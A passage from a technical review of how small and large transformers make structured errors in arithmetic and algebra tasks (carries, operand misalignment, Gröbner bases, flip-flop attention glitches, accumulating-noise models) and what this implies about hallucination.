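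Accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned a general method, because accurate answers can also come from a method that works only locally. Ji and colleagues trained a small network to invert 2×2 matrices whose entries were all within 0.01 of those of one fixed matrix. Its average error was below 0.0001, but in 97.4% of cases it was using one of two linear formulas, both close to the linear approximation of the inverse around the fixed matrix. These formulas are inaccurate for matrices far from it. Charton's models cover a much wider range of inputs, so the same explanation is unlikely to apply to them.

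### Approximate errors and rule-following errors

The rules for the GCD models predict the exact wrong answer, such as 5 for a pair with GCD 15. A condition number of 640 predicts that a model will probably fail to invert a matrix, but not which digits it will output. The matrix models' errors are therefore approximate rather than strictly structured, though they are not random hallucinations, at least where the answer is close to the solution or has the right eigenvalues. An error can also follow a rule exactly without being close to the solution, as when the base-27 Collatz model gives four times the correct value.

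A near miss is also easier with real numbers than in exact arithmetic. If a model writes 3.15 instead of 3.14, the result is still useful for most purposes. In arithmetic modulo 7, 3 is no closer to 4 than to 6, and replacing the 3 in x − 3 = 0 with either changes the solution.

Malhou, Perret and Lauter (2025), in *HATSolver*, trained transformers on a problem of this kind. A Gröbner basis is a standard form of a system of polynomial equations, with the same solutions but easier to solve. Their model computed Gröbner bases for systems with 13 unknowns and coefficients modulo 7. They measured how often the whole answer was right and how often it contained the right monomials, which are the terms without their coefficients. The results depended on the density of the systems, a setting that controls how many terms the equations contain:

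| Density | Entire answer right | Monomials right | Share of wrong answers with the right monomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52.5% | 65% | 26% |
| 90% | 61.2% | 94% | 85% |

So wrong answers can keep part of the solution in exact arithmetic too, although how often they do varies greatly with the inputs. This is partly due to the encoding. The vocabulary has no token for a coefficient of 0, so replacing one coefficient with another can never change which monomials appear. At least 99.7% of the individual tokens were correct at every density, but a mostly correct answer is not necessarily useful, because a single wrong coefficient usually gives a system with different solutions.

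When the answers are whole numbers, wrong ones can be numerically close to the correct ones. *An Encoder-Transformer Architecture for Recognition of the Jordan Structure of a Matrix* (2026) reports that a model trained to identify the block sizes in a standard form of a matrix is typically off by at most 1 when it is wrong. But matrices with different block sizes are of different types, so even an error of 1 gives the wrong type.

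Tolerance explains only part of the difficulty of exact problems. *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models reached about 90% accuracy with rational coefficients but only 50 to 70% over finite fields, such as the integers modulo 7. Arithmetic is exact in both cases, so tolerance does not explain the gap, and its cause is unknown.

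Having a correct property is also weak evidence that a predicted Gröbner basis is right. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that it is easy to check that a set of polynomials is a Gröbner basis but hard to check that it is one for the original system. In Malhou and colleagues' experiments, every correct answer has a triangular form, in which one polynomial contains only the last unknown and each of the others expresses one other unknown in terms of it. Any set of polynomials in this form is a Gröbner basis of some system, so a wrong answer that keeps the form would always pass the easy check.

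## Addition: lost carries, misplaced digits and shrinking approximations

Like a GCD, a sum has one exact answer, but a wrong sum can be numerically close to it, as many wrong answers to matrix problems are. How close depends on which step of the calculation failed.

### Four wrong answers to one sum

The school method works through the columns from right to left. In each column it adds the two digits and any carry from the right, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more. For 472,815 + 135,364, the column totals from right to left are 9, 7, 11, 8, 10 and 6, and the answer is 608,179. Here are four ways to get it wrong:

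| Mistake | Wrong answer | Compared with 608,179 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the carry from the column that totals 10 | 508,179 | 100,000 too small |
| Adding a carry after the column that totals 9 | 608,189 | 10 too large |
| Shifting the first number one place to the left | 4,863,514 | about 8 times too large |
| Not stopping at the end of the answer | 608,179,179 | about 1,000 times too large |

A carry mistake changes the answer by a power of ten and may make only one digit wrong, whereas shifting a number makes almost all of the digits wrong.

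Carries are hardest to determine where the digits of a column add up to 9, because such a column passes on a carry only if it receives one. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units column passes through two such columns and becomes the leading 1 of 1,000. A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to work out this 1 before writing any other digit.

### A circuit that lacks one case

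Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, took apart a one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers. They recorded which digits each part of the model read, and how much the loss rose when they disabled that part. In their reconstruction, the model calculates a middle digit of the answer from three columns, its own and the next two to the right. It adds a carry in two cases:

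1. The digits of the next column add up to 10 or more.
2. The digits of the next column add up to 9, and those of the column after it add up to 10 or more.

These rules are enough for 45 + 55 = 100, but not for 445 + 555. The hundreds and tens columns both add up to 9, so neither case applies at the thousands digit and the model adds no carry there. It answers 0000 instead of 1000. A model that always used these rules would get only around 1% of random five-digit sums wrong, so testing on random sums would hardly reveal the error.

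Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis, then confirmed that the model had a high loss on such sums even though they had made them more common in training. The Collatz study instead started with the wrong answers and worked back to a rule. A high loss shows that the model fails on these sums, but not whether it writes the digits that the rules predict. Sums that need a carry through a 9 have the lowest final loss of any question type in the paper, which looks odd, but this group includes easy cases with a single 9, and Quirke and Barez warn that the figures are not very informative.

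Transformers in general do not share this small model's gap. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in two-layer models the first layer mostly adds the digits and the second determines where to carry. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes an algorithm that labels each column as carrying, not carrying or uncertain, and uses the column to the right to resolve an uncertain one. This algorithm can correctly compute 555 + 448 = 1,003, where the carry again passes through two columns whose digits sum to 9.

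Runs of carries also cause errors in sums longer than those in training. When *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) tested models on 20-digit sums, almost all the failures involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly the first and second.

### Leading digits first

A model that is still learning to add makes different mistakes from a child who is learning the school method. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999, such as

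349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740.

A child who has mastered only the units column will get the final 0 right. The model learned the digits in order from the thousands down to the units, so partway through training its answer to this question would typically start with 17 and end in two unreliable digits.

The model still learned the thousands digit first when Zhao and colleagues reversed the answers, so that 1740 became 0471 and the model had to write the units digit first, but it took longer to learn overall. The order also stayed the same when they reversed the digits in the operands, scrambled the output in two different ways, or made the model ten times larger. It partly changed in one variant of the architecture, which lets every position in the text so far draw on every other. In that variant, the units digit eventually overtook the tens.

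Zhao and colleagues explain the order by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The hundreds digit of one operand gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum, since larger operands make larger sums. No single operand digit gives any information about the other digits of the sum. For example, if the first operand ends in 9, the sum is still equally likely to end in any digit, because the other three operands are random.

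A lower digit of the sum is easier to predict given the carry out of its column. Suppose one of the four digits in the hundreds column is a 9 and the column passes no carry to the thousands. Then the other three digits must be 0, no carry can have arrived from the tens, and the hundreds digit of the sum is 9. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model first learns the thousands digit from the direct correlation, and in the process learns to represent the carry out of the hundreds column. This makes the hundreds digit learnable, and so on down to the units. Consistent with this, the mutual information between the operand digits and the model's predictions reached its level in the data one column at a time, and the loss fell sharply each time.

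If this is right, a model that cannot learn the higher digits should not learn the lower ones either. Zhao and colleagues tested this with reversed answers by replacing the thousands digit with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model then did no better than chance on the other three digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Randomising the units digit did not stop it from learning the other digits.

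Random digits also make training noisier, which might have caused the failure. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues kept all the answers correct but left the thousands digit out of the loss. The error rates for the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing, for all 800,000 steps. When they left out the hundreds digit instead, the error rates for the tens and units stayed near 90%, while the thousands digit improved but remained unreliable.

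The thousands digit comes last in a reversed answer, so the model cannot use it when writing the others. Training on it must instead make the other digits learnable by changing the shared parameters. This is surprising for the units digit, which needs no carry. Similarly, in the Collatz experiments, odd-base models learned less when they had to give only the loop lengths than when they had to calculate the whole step.

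These controls do not prove that the model gains knowledge of the carry from the thousands digit. The dependence also varies with the output order. With answers in the normal order, a model trained on random hundreds digits still learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long.

### Errors that shrink

As the model learns the leading digits, its wrong answers move closer to the right ones. Zhao and colleagues plotted the difference between the correct sum and the prediction at three stages of training with reversed answers:

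| Training steps | Range of differences in the plot |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,800 | −800 to 800 |
| 8,000 to 12,000 | −100 to 100 |
| 60,000 to 64,000 | −20 to 20 |

At each stage, the differences roughly followed a bell curve centred on zero. Zhao and colleagues compare the model to an approximation algorithm that becomes more precise, although the loss rewards only correct digits.

Much of this follows from the order in which the model learns the digits. A model that gets the first two digits of a four-digit sum right and guesses the last two can't be off by more than 99. Small errors will also be more common than large ones, because more pairs of two-digit endings are close together than far apart. The bell curve is therefore weak evidence that the model estimates the sum as a quantity. An answer of 1,998 for 2,003 would be better evidence, because every digit is wrong but the answer is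 off by only 5.

Fully trained models handle carries well. Zhao and colleagues took models that had reached at least 97% accuracy and tested them on sums in which every column produces the largest possible carry. Accuracy was 99.99% for two operands and 95.2% for four.

### From two digits to three

Models that add well at one length often fail at another. Shintani (2026) investigated why in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). Shintani trained very small transformers with one or two layers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, padded with zeros, as in 49+07=056. The models still failed on three-digit sums, although the training data included every single-column calculation those sums require (all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry).

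Shintani separates four causes and tests each by adding examples that should remove it:

| Cause of failure | Added examples that helped | Sums tested | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar layout | The same sums, padded to three digits | Numbers up to 99, in three-digit layout | 0.08% | 44% |
| Hundreds digit treated as a carry signal | Targeted carry examples | Three-digit, no carry into the hundreds | 0% | 3.3% |
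| Right upper digits, wrong lower digits | Lower digits paired with the correct upper digits | Three-digit, no carry into the hundreds | 31% | 54% |
| Wrong tens digit | Examples aimed at the direction of the error | Three-digit, with a carry into the thousands | 66% | 82% |

Changing how a sum is written can cause errors that have nothing to do with arithmetic. A model that got 92% of two-digit sums right failed almost completely when Shintani wrote the same sums as 049+007=0056. Only training on the new layout helped. Four other ways of encoding digit positions left accuracy below 0.1%, although two of them increased the share of correct tokens.

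The second problem comes from the training answers. When two two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The models kept treating the hundreds digit as a carry signal in three-digit sums, so they favoured 0 as the hundreds digit of 241 + 320 = 561. The even-base Collatz models had similarly learned that answers always end in an odd digit, but unlike the carry signal, that pattern holds for every correct answer.

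Shintani checked the raw scores the models gave each candidate digit. On one set of sums, the carry signal outscored the correct digit by 288 points on average. When duplicates of earlier examples were added, the carry signal still led by 336 points. When the same number of targeted examples were added instead, the correct digit led by 110. The repair thus depended on what the new examples contained, not on additional training.

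Overall accuracy was still only 3.3% because the lower digits were wrong. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the repaired models got the first two digits right 69% of the time, but they got both remaining digits right in only 5% of those cases. Shintani then compared several sets of extra training examples. Training on the upper digits alone barely helped, training on the lower digits alone raised accuracy from 31% to 40%, and training on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised it to 54%. The ranking was the same in a larger model. The missing skill was therefore combining the parts of the answer, not calculating either part separately.

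In the larger model, 95 to 97% of the remaining errors with the first two digits right had only the tens digit wrong. That digit was on average about 2 too low when the tens column produced no carry and about 1 too high when it did. Shintani calls this a carry-conditioned error, but the direction alone is weak evidence for it. The correct tens digit averages about 6 when the column produces no carry and about 3 when it does, so random guesses would also be too low on average in the first case and too high in the second. The intervention is stronger evidence, because the examples aimed at the direction of the error beat the control in nine of ten training runs.

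Shintani prepared a separate starting model for each experiment, so the four causes are not successive stages in the development of one model. The control models in the third experiment already scored 31 to 42%, far above the best results of the second. The added examples also changed the training set, so later scores no longer measure generalisation from two-digit sums alone.

### Long sums in large models

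Large language models also make mistakes in addition when they have to add long numbers without a calculator. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models available in 2025 to add pairs of random numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums for each length. They looked for three types of error:

- In a misalignment error, the first six digits of the answer match the sum that results from shifting one operand by up to ten places.
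- In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit is 1 too small after a column that totals 10, or 1 too large after a column that totals 9.
- In a runaway error, the answer is at least 50% longer than it should be.

The wrong answers 508,179 and 608,189 in the first example are both close-carry errors. Losing the carry from the column that totals 11 would not be a close-carry error.

Misalignment and close carries together cover more than half of each model's errors:

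| Developer | Model | Errors that fit either type |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the operands.

Bie and colleagues use fixed criteria that random answers would rarely meet, to avoid fitting the categories to the mistakes after the fact. The 20 possible shifts give at most 20 different six-digit beginnings out of about a million, so a random answer would count as misaligned about 0.002% of the time. Bie and colleagues also exclude answers that just repeat one of the operands. The two categories overlap little, with 543 of their roughly 18,000 answers fitting both.

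Bie and colleagues give no such chance rate for close carries, but it is easy to estimate. About a fifth of all columns total 9 or 10, and after such a column only one of the nine possible wrong digits counts as a close carry, so a random wrong digit would qualify about 2% of the time. They also counted every combination of digit error and column total, and the two that define close carries were much more common than any other.

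Bie and colleagues then tested whether models fail at each close carry independently. If they do, with probability p each time, a model gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 46% for p = 5% and n = 15. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, set p to match each model's overall error rate and predicted where the first mistake would occur. The predictions were often close, especially for Gemma 3, although several models did better than predicted on the last close carry. Independent failures suggest noise. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute another language model's off-by-one errors to noise.

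The percentages in the table describe only how an error begins. An answer needs to match for only six digits to count as misaligned, even if it is a hundred digits long, and the close-carry test ignores everything after the first wrong digit. Neither error type predicts which sums a model will get wrong.

The misalignments reflect how the models tokenize numbers, since the usual shift is the length of one full token. GPT-4o splits numbers into tokens of up to three digits, as Claude Opus 4.1 appears to, and both most often shifted an operand by three places. Gemma gives each digit its own token, as the Gemini models appear to, and all of them typically shifted an operand by one place. GPT-5, which also uses three-digit tokens, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three and no shorter token was left at the end. But the models with single-digit tokens misaligned operands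 more often overall, so longer tokens do not explain why misalignment happens.

### Task, number format or training?

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained transformers with 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers. With a space between the digits, their best model got 89% of the products right, and two other runs got 80% and 78%. Without spaces, the model got 1%. They suggest that each space gives the model a separate place to prepare the next digit. But the spaces also lengthen the sequence, which gives the model more steps of computation, and they trained only one model without spaces, so the reason for the gap remains uncertain.

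The model learned the first and last digits of the product first and the middle ones last. This order matches the structure of the task, since the outermost columns each involve one pair of input digits, while the middle columns involve up to four pairs and larger carries. Zhao and colleagues' models also learned from both ends when they multiplied a long number by a single digit, whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards.

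The remaining errors in Satariyan and colleagues' model were mostly in the two middle digits, and the wrong digits were almost always off by one. A carry that is off by one would produce such errors. But the model represents the digits 0 to 9 as points on a circle, so a small inaccuracy in the digit itself could have the same effect.

Other models make quite different errors on the same operation. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small pretrained language models on 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of these wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% expected if wrong digits were random. An error of one changes a digit's parity, so at most 7.3% of these errors can be off by one, and a single lost carry cannot explain most of them. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were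 off by one.

Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B preserved the parity of the tens digit no more often than chance. The format cannot be the whole reason, because Gemma reads one digit at a time, as the Qwen models do. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of Llama and Gemma, below 30%, may be too low for a pattern to appear. But Qwen3.5-2B had an accuracy of 26.5% on products of two three-digit numbers, and it preserved the parity of 91% of its wrong hundreds digits. So the pattern must also depend on how each model was built or trained, although no experiment has yet isolated the cause.

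The task, the number format and the training each explain different features of the errors. Long runs of carries are hard because of the task itself, while the size of a misalignment depends on the number format. The training data determine which shortcuts a model can learn, such as the carry signal in the hundreds place. The order in which the model learns the digits determines which ones are still unreliable at a given point in training. That order depends on which correlations in the data are easiest to learn, and changing the direction in which the digits are written did not reverse it.

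Addition errors are less strictly structured than those of the GCD and odd-base Collatz models. In large models, one can usually recognise the type of mistake but not predict the whole wrong answer from the question. Quirke and Barez's rules do predict a whole wrong answer, 0 for 445 + 555. A list of their model's actual answers to such sums would be enough to test this prediction.

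## Errors without a visible rule, and hallucination in language models

Charton and Narayanan cite the earlier results on eigenvalues and GCDs as a sign that small mathematical transformers do not hallucinate, and their own Collatz models are consistent with this. But three tasks are limited evidence for a general claim, and the base-1000 GCD model that gave 18 different answers to pairs with GCD 1 is an exception. A clearer counterexample comes from a task without arithmetic, in which a transformer only has to remember one bit.

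### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained transformers on sequences of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction w (write) stores the bit after it, i (ignore) leaves the stored bit alone, and r (read) asks for the stored bit. The name comes from the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores a single bit. In the sequence

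w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0

the last bit has to be 0, because the only write stored a 0 and the next two bits follow ignore instructions. After w 0 i 1 w 1 r, the correct bit would be 1, since the second write replaces the first.

The task takes a single lookup, in which the model finds the most recent w and copies the bit that follows it. Attention was invented for this kind of retrieval. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can do this. Their main model was much larger, with six layers and 19 million parameters, about the size of the models in the Collatz experiments.

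They trained it on 160,000 sequences of 256 instructions, of which about 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. They then tested it on similar sequences and on two unusual kinds:

| Test set | Share of ignores | Sequences | Reads to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

Except for a few that had not trained properly, the models made no errors on sequences like the training data. On the sparse and dense sequences, they answered most reads correctly, but nearly all made occasional mistakes, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches.

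The wrong answers carry no information, because the only wrong bit is the opposite of the right one. A rule for these errors would have to predict which reads fail, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a simple one is unlikely. They trained 500 copies of the main model that differed only in their random starting parameters and training examples. The error rates varied widely between copies, and even between checkpoints of the same training run. The failed reads were not concentrated at any particular distance from the last write, and the number of errors did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The Collatz errors, by contrast, followed one rule in nearly all of the 56 bases.

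Since greedy decoding is deterministic, some complicated rule does describe each copy's errors, but it would differ from copy to copy.

Liu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, with one layer and 133,000 parameters. It trained for a twentieth as many steps as the transformer, yet it answered every read in all three test sets correctly in all 100 runs. An LSTM updates a fixed-size set of numbers as it processes a sequence, so it can remember a bit by leaving those numbers unchanged. A transformer has no such running memory and must find the relevant write again at every read.

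This comparison distinguishes glitches from the GCD errors. LSTMs trained on GCDs learned about as many divisors as transformers did, because neither could read the missing divisors from the digits. On the flip-flop task, the required bit is plainly present in the input, and only the transformer's way of retrieving it fails.

A difference in testing weakens the counterexample. The Collatz test numbers came from the same distribution as the training numbers, while the flip-flop glitches appeared only on sequences that are very rare in training. The probabilities imply that fewer than 80 of the 4.2 million reads in a whole training run come 100 or more instructions after the last write, compared with about 27% of reads in the sparse test set. So the experiments show that a small transformer can fail without a visible rule on inputs its training barely covered, even when it makes no errors on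 ordinary ones.

Distance cannot fully explain the errors, because the models also failed on the dense sequences, where a write occurs about every two instructions and the correct bit is therefore usually close by.

### How a lookup can go wrong

Liu and colleagues first rule out the simple explanation that the model uses only the last few symbols. Such a model would have to guess on most sparse sequences, where the real models were mostly right, and this limit would not explain why the real models failed on dense ones.

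They then propose two ways in which attention itself could fail. In the first, the model's attention spreads too thinly. Attention gives each position a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, in proportion to e raised to the score. If all scores lie between −m and m, then in a sequence of T positions no single weight can exceed

e^(2m) / (e^(2m) + T − 1).

For m = 4, the limit is 85% at 512 positions and 37% at 5,120, so a model with bounded scores cannot keep its attention concentrated on a single position as the sequence grows.

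This need not cause an error. The model can discard whatever the ignored positions contribute, and then only the other writes compete with the right one. But dense sequences contain about 115 writes on average, compared with 26 in training, so dilution might explain some of the failures on them.

Forcing attention onto one position creates a different risk, that of settling on the wrong one. Liu and colleagues analyse a one-layer model that marks each position with a number proportional to its place in the sequence. The score that position i gives to position j then contains a term proportional to i × j. If the coefficient of this term is positive, attention goes to the latest positions once the sequence is long enough, even if they hold only ignored symbols. If it is negative, attention goes to an early write over a recent one. The lookup works at every length only if the coefficient is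 exactly zero. With a very small nonzero coefficient, it still fails, but at longer lengths.

They observed something similar in practice. They trained a one-layer model on sequences of length 500 and tested it on a sequence of length 834 with only two writes. At early positions, the model correctly attended to the most recent write, but towards the end its attention had drifted entirely to nearby positions that contained nothing useful. Another one-layer model, trained to focus its attention sharply, attended to the first write and ignored a later one.

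These cases make the two mechanisms credible, but they come from one-layer models. In the six-layer models, the computation is spread over 48 attention heads, and Liu and colleagues did not trace individual errors to either mechanism. They describe their analysis as preliminary.

### Remedies for glitches

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy. These are the main results:

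| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data | Far fewer, and none in 6 of 25 runs |
| More training on the usual sequences | Fewer on sparse sequences, more on dense ones |
| Randomly switching off half of the input vectors' entries during training | About 100 times fewer on sparse sequences |
| Penalising attention that is spread out | About 10 times fewer |
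| Fixed instead of learned position markers | Fewer on dense sequences, no clear change on sparse ones |

Training on the rare sequences worked best by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues conclude that only this and recurrence, as in the LSTM, "work perfectly". That overstates the effect of the rare sequences, since 19 of the 25 runs trained on them still made at least one error. None of the other changes removed the glitches completely.

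They also gave large language models a version of the task disguised as a story. Alice turned a light on or off, Bob ate a banana or an apple, and the model had to say whether the light was on. Among models from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, larger ones did better, but all got worse as the story grew longer. In May 2023, GPT-4 handled the original symbols correctly in sequences of length up to 400 but failed on one of length 1,000.

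Those models are now several generations old, so the results are historical. Liu and colleagues suggested that internal glitches cause some of the reasoning errors in large models, but they considered confirming this far beyond the scope of their paper, partly because nobody can cleanly isolate a single lookup inside such a model.

### Small errors that cross a threshold

Three years later, Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, investigated the same suspicion by working out how accuracy should fall as a task gets longer if small attention errors accumulate. They compared this prediction with the accuracy of large language models, rather than looking for faulty lookups inside a model.

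Their account begins with a hypothetical transformer that solves the task perfectly. The real model behaves like this ideal one with slightly wrong parameters, so its attention gives a little weight to irrelevant positions. As a result, its final vector before each output token differs from the ideal vector by some error. If the error is small, the nearest token is still the correct one, and choosing it removes the error. The model writes a wrong token only when the length of the error exceeds a threshold, τ.

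To get a formula, Raju and Netrapalli consider the largest error that occurs while the model writes an answer. They assume that it has q independent components, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s × c. Here c is the length of the task, such as the number of digits to add, and s is a constant. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qs²/τ².

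Γ is the gamma function, an integral that extends the factorial to fractions, and γ is the same integral cut off at the value after the comma. The formula has two adjustable parameters:

- r is the noise rate. The product rc² is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold, so the average error reaches the threshold at the length c = 1/√r.
- q is the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. Raju and Netrapalli relate it to the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

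For q = 4, the formula reduces to a = 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), where x = 2/(rc²). When Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 reverse a list, the best-fitting values are close to q = 4 and r = 0.00025. For a list of 60 items, rc² is 0.9 and x is 2.22, which gives an accuracy of 65%. The next table compares this with a model that makes independent mistakes at a constant rate per item, set to give the same accuracy at 60 items:

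| Length of list | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 60 | 65% | 65% |
| 120 | 11% | 42% |

Accumulating errors leave short tasks almost untouched and then cause a steep fall. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent errors fits their data badly. (Bie and colleagues' assumption of independent carry mistakes often worked well, but they tested it on sums with a fixed number of close carries, so their result does not say how the error rate changes with length.)

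### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts in total. The models could write out their reasoning but were told not to use code. The fitted values of r give the following lengths at which the average error reaches the threshold, where accuracy has dropped to between 55% and 75%:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
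|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 items | 66 items | 141 items |
| Adding decimal numbers | 16 digits | 16 digits | No fit |
| Adding by a prescribed algorithm | 24 digits | 32 digits | 21 digits |
| Adding binary numbers | 11 digits | 15 digits | 14 digits |
| Multiplying by 7,869 | 7 digits | 8 digits | 11 digits |

The curve fits 23 of the 24 combinations of task and model well, with some deviations, such as overestimating Flash's accuracy on short lists. The exception is Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varies erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths. The curve did fit when they made Pro follow a fixed algorithm, which supports their suspicion.

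The good fit supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the mechanism. Any process that tolerates disturbances up to a limit would produce a plateau followed by a fall, and two adjustable parameters can match many such curves. Raju and Netrapalli did not measure the attention errors directly.

The fitted values of q also cast doubt on the idea that it counts plausible wrong tokens. In binary addition, each digit has only one wrong alternative, so q should be small. Yet it lies between 5 and 10, compared with about 2 for ordinary addition by Flash and DeepSeek, although tokens that hold several binary digits would allow more mistakes. In a task whose intermediate results all lie between −9 and 9, q is 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, even though both models have the same 18 possible wrong values.

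Raju and Netrapalli let the standard deviation grow in proportion to c, which is right if errors from different positions reinforce one another. If those errors were independent, it would grow with √c. Both versions fit the data equally well on average, so the data don't show how the errors add up. Raju and Netrapalli chose the first because it made q easier to interpret.

An intervention provides more direct support. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash multiply numbers by turning them into polynomials, which attaches a label such as x³ to each digit. The labels should help if the errors come from attention straying to similar-looking digits. With the new prompt, the length at which the average error reaches the threshold rose from 7 to 16 digits, and Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the multiplication algorithm and made the model write down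 more intermediate results, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

### A plausible answer from a noisy process

In slides for their conference talk on *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli show the answer of an unnamed language model to one addition problem:

| | |
|---|---|
| Problem | 9,627,541,239 + 2,928,938,366 |
| Model's answer | 12,556,479,065 |
| Correct answer | 12,556,479,605 |

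The answer has the right length and nine of its eleven digits are correct. It is off by 540, or one part in 23 million. Few people would notice the mistake without redoing the calculation.

The model seems to have swapped the 6 and the 0, which might suggest a rule. A lost carry would not explain the answer. The hundreds digit is 2 + 3 plus a carry of 1 from the tens, so losing that carry would make the answer end in 505, not 065. The answer also fits neither of the two main error types in Bie and colleagues' classification of long sums.

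Under the noise model, the error can occur without a rule about digits or a faulty method of addition. The model calculates correctly until the accumulated error crosses the threshold and it outputs a competing token instead of the correct one. If the model writes digits in groups of three, counted from the right, then 065 in place of 605 is a single wrong token. If it writes one digit at a time, two tokens are wrong, and two wrong digits picked at random would form a swap once in 81 cases. The answer looks plausible because noise changed only a small part of an otherwise correct calculation.

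Noise of this kind cannot explain most of the Collatz errors. The base-27 model was right on nearly all inputs with some binary suffixes and wrong on nearly all inputs with others, although the numbers were about equally long. If the noise rate depended on length, it would be about the same for both groups. The Collatz models failed to make a distinction, whereas Raju and Netrapalli describe models that have learned the method but carry it out unreliably. Both kinds of failure can occur in the same network.

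### Does supervised training prevent hallucination?

Charton and Narayanan link the difference between their models and language models to training. Their models learn with supervision, from questions paired with correct answers, whereas language models first learn from large collections of text without supervision. This may explain the difference, because a supervised model is trained only on true statements, such as the correct value of κ(n) for each n, while a language model learns which text is plausible, and plausible text can be false.

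The flip-flop experiments are evidence against this explanation. The main experiments were supervised in the relevant sense, since the models learned only to give the bit after each r, and every training answer was correct. Liu and colleagues also trained models to predict every symbol in the sequence, as a language model does. These models had to learn what a plausible sequence looks like, including the random bits after w and i. Both kinds of model had similar failures on unusual sequences, so the difference in training method does not account for the glitches.

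Kalai and colleagues object that a language model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their proof compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Let V be the number of true statements and E the number of plausible false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The classifier can go wrong in two ways:

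1. It may accept some of the false statements, say a share f of them. Each has a probability above 1/E, so the model produces these falsehoods with a total probability of more than f.
2. It may reject true statements, which make up, say, a share g of the training text. If the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, it gives everything the classifier rejects a total probability of about g. At most V/E of this belongs to true statements, because no rejected statement has a probability above 1/E. The remainder, at least g − V/E, belongs to false ones.

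The language model produces falsehoods with a probability of at least about f + g − V/E. The classifier's error rate on an equal mixture of true and false statements is (f + g)/2, so when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, the language model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.

The proof requires only that the model's total probability for the statements the classifier accepts match their total frequency. Cross-entropy training pushes the model towards this match, just as it pushed the GCD models towards the frequencies of the answers in each class. The conclusion need not hold for a model without this match, so Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

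### Facts without a pattern

The argument is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A person's name does not reveal the date, so a model cannot recognise a true birthday it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

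This estimate would be far off for the Collatz experiments. More than 99.9% of the training examples appear only once, so the base-24 model should be wrong nearly every time, but it is right 99.7% of the time. The estimate fails because a rule connects n with κ(n), and the model can learn that rule from some examples and apply it to others.

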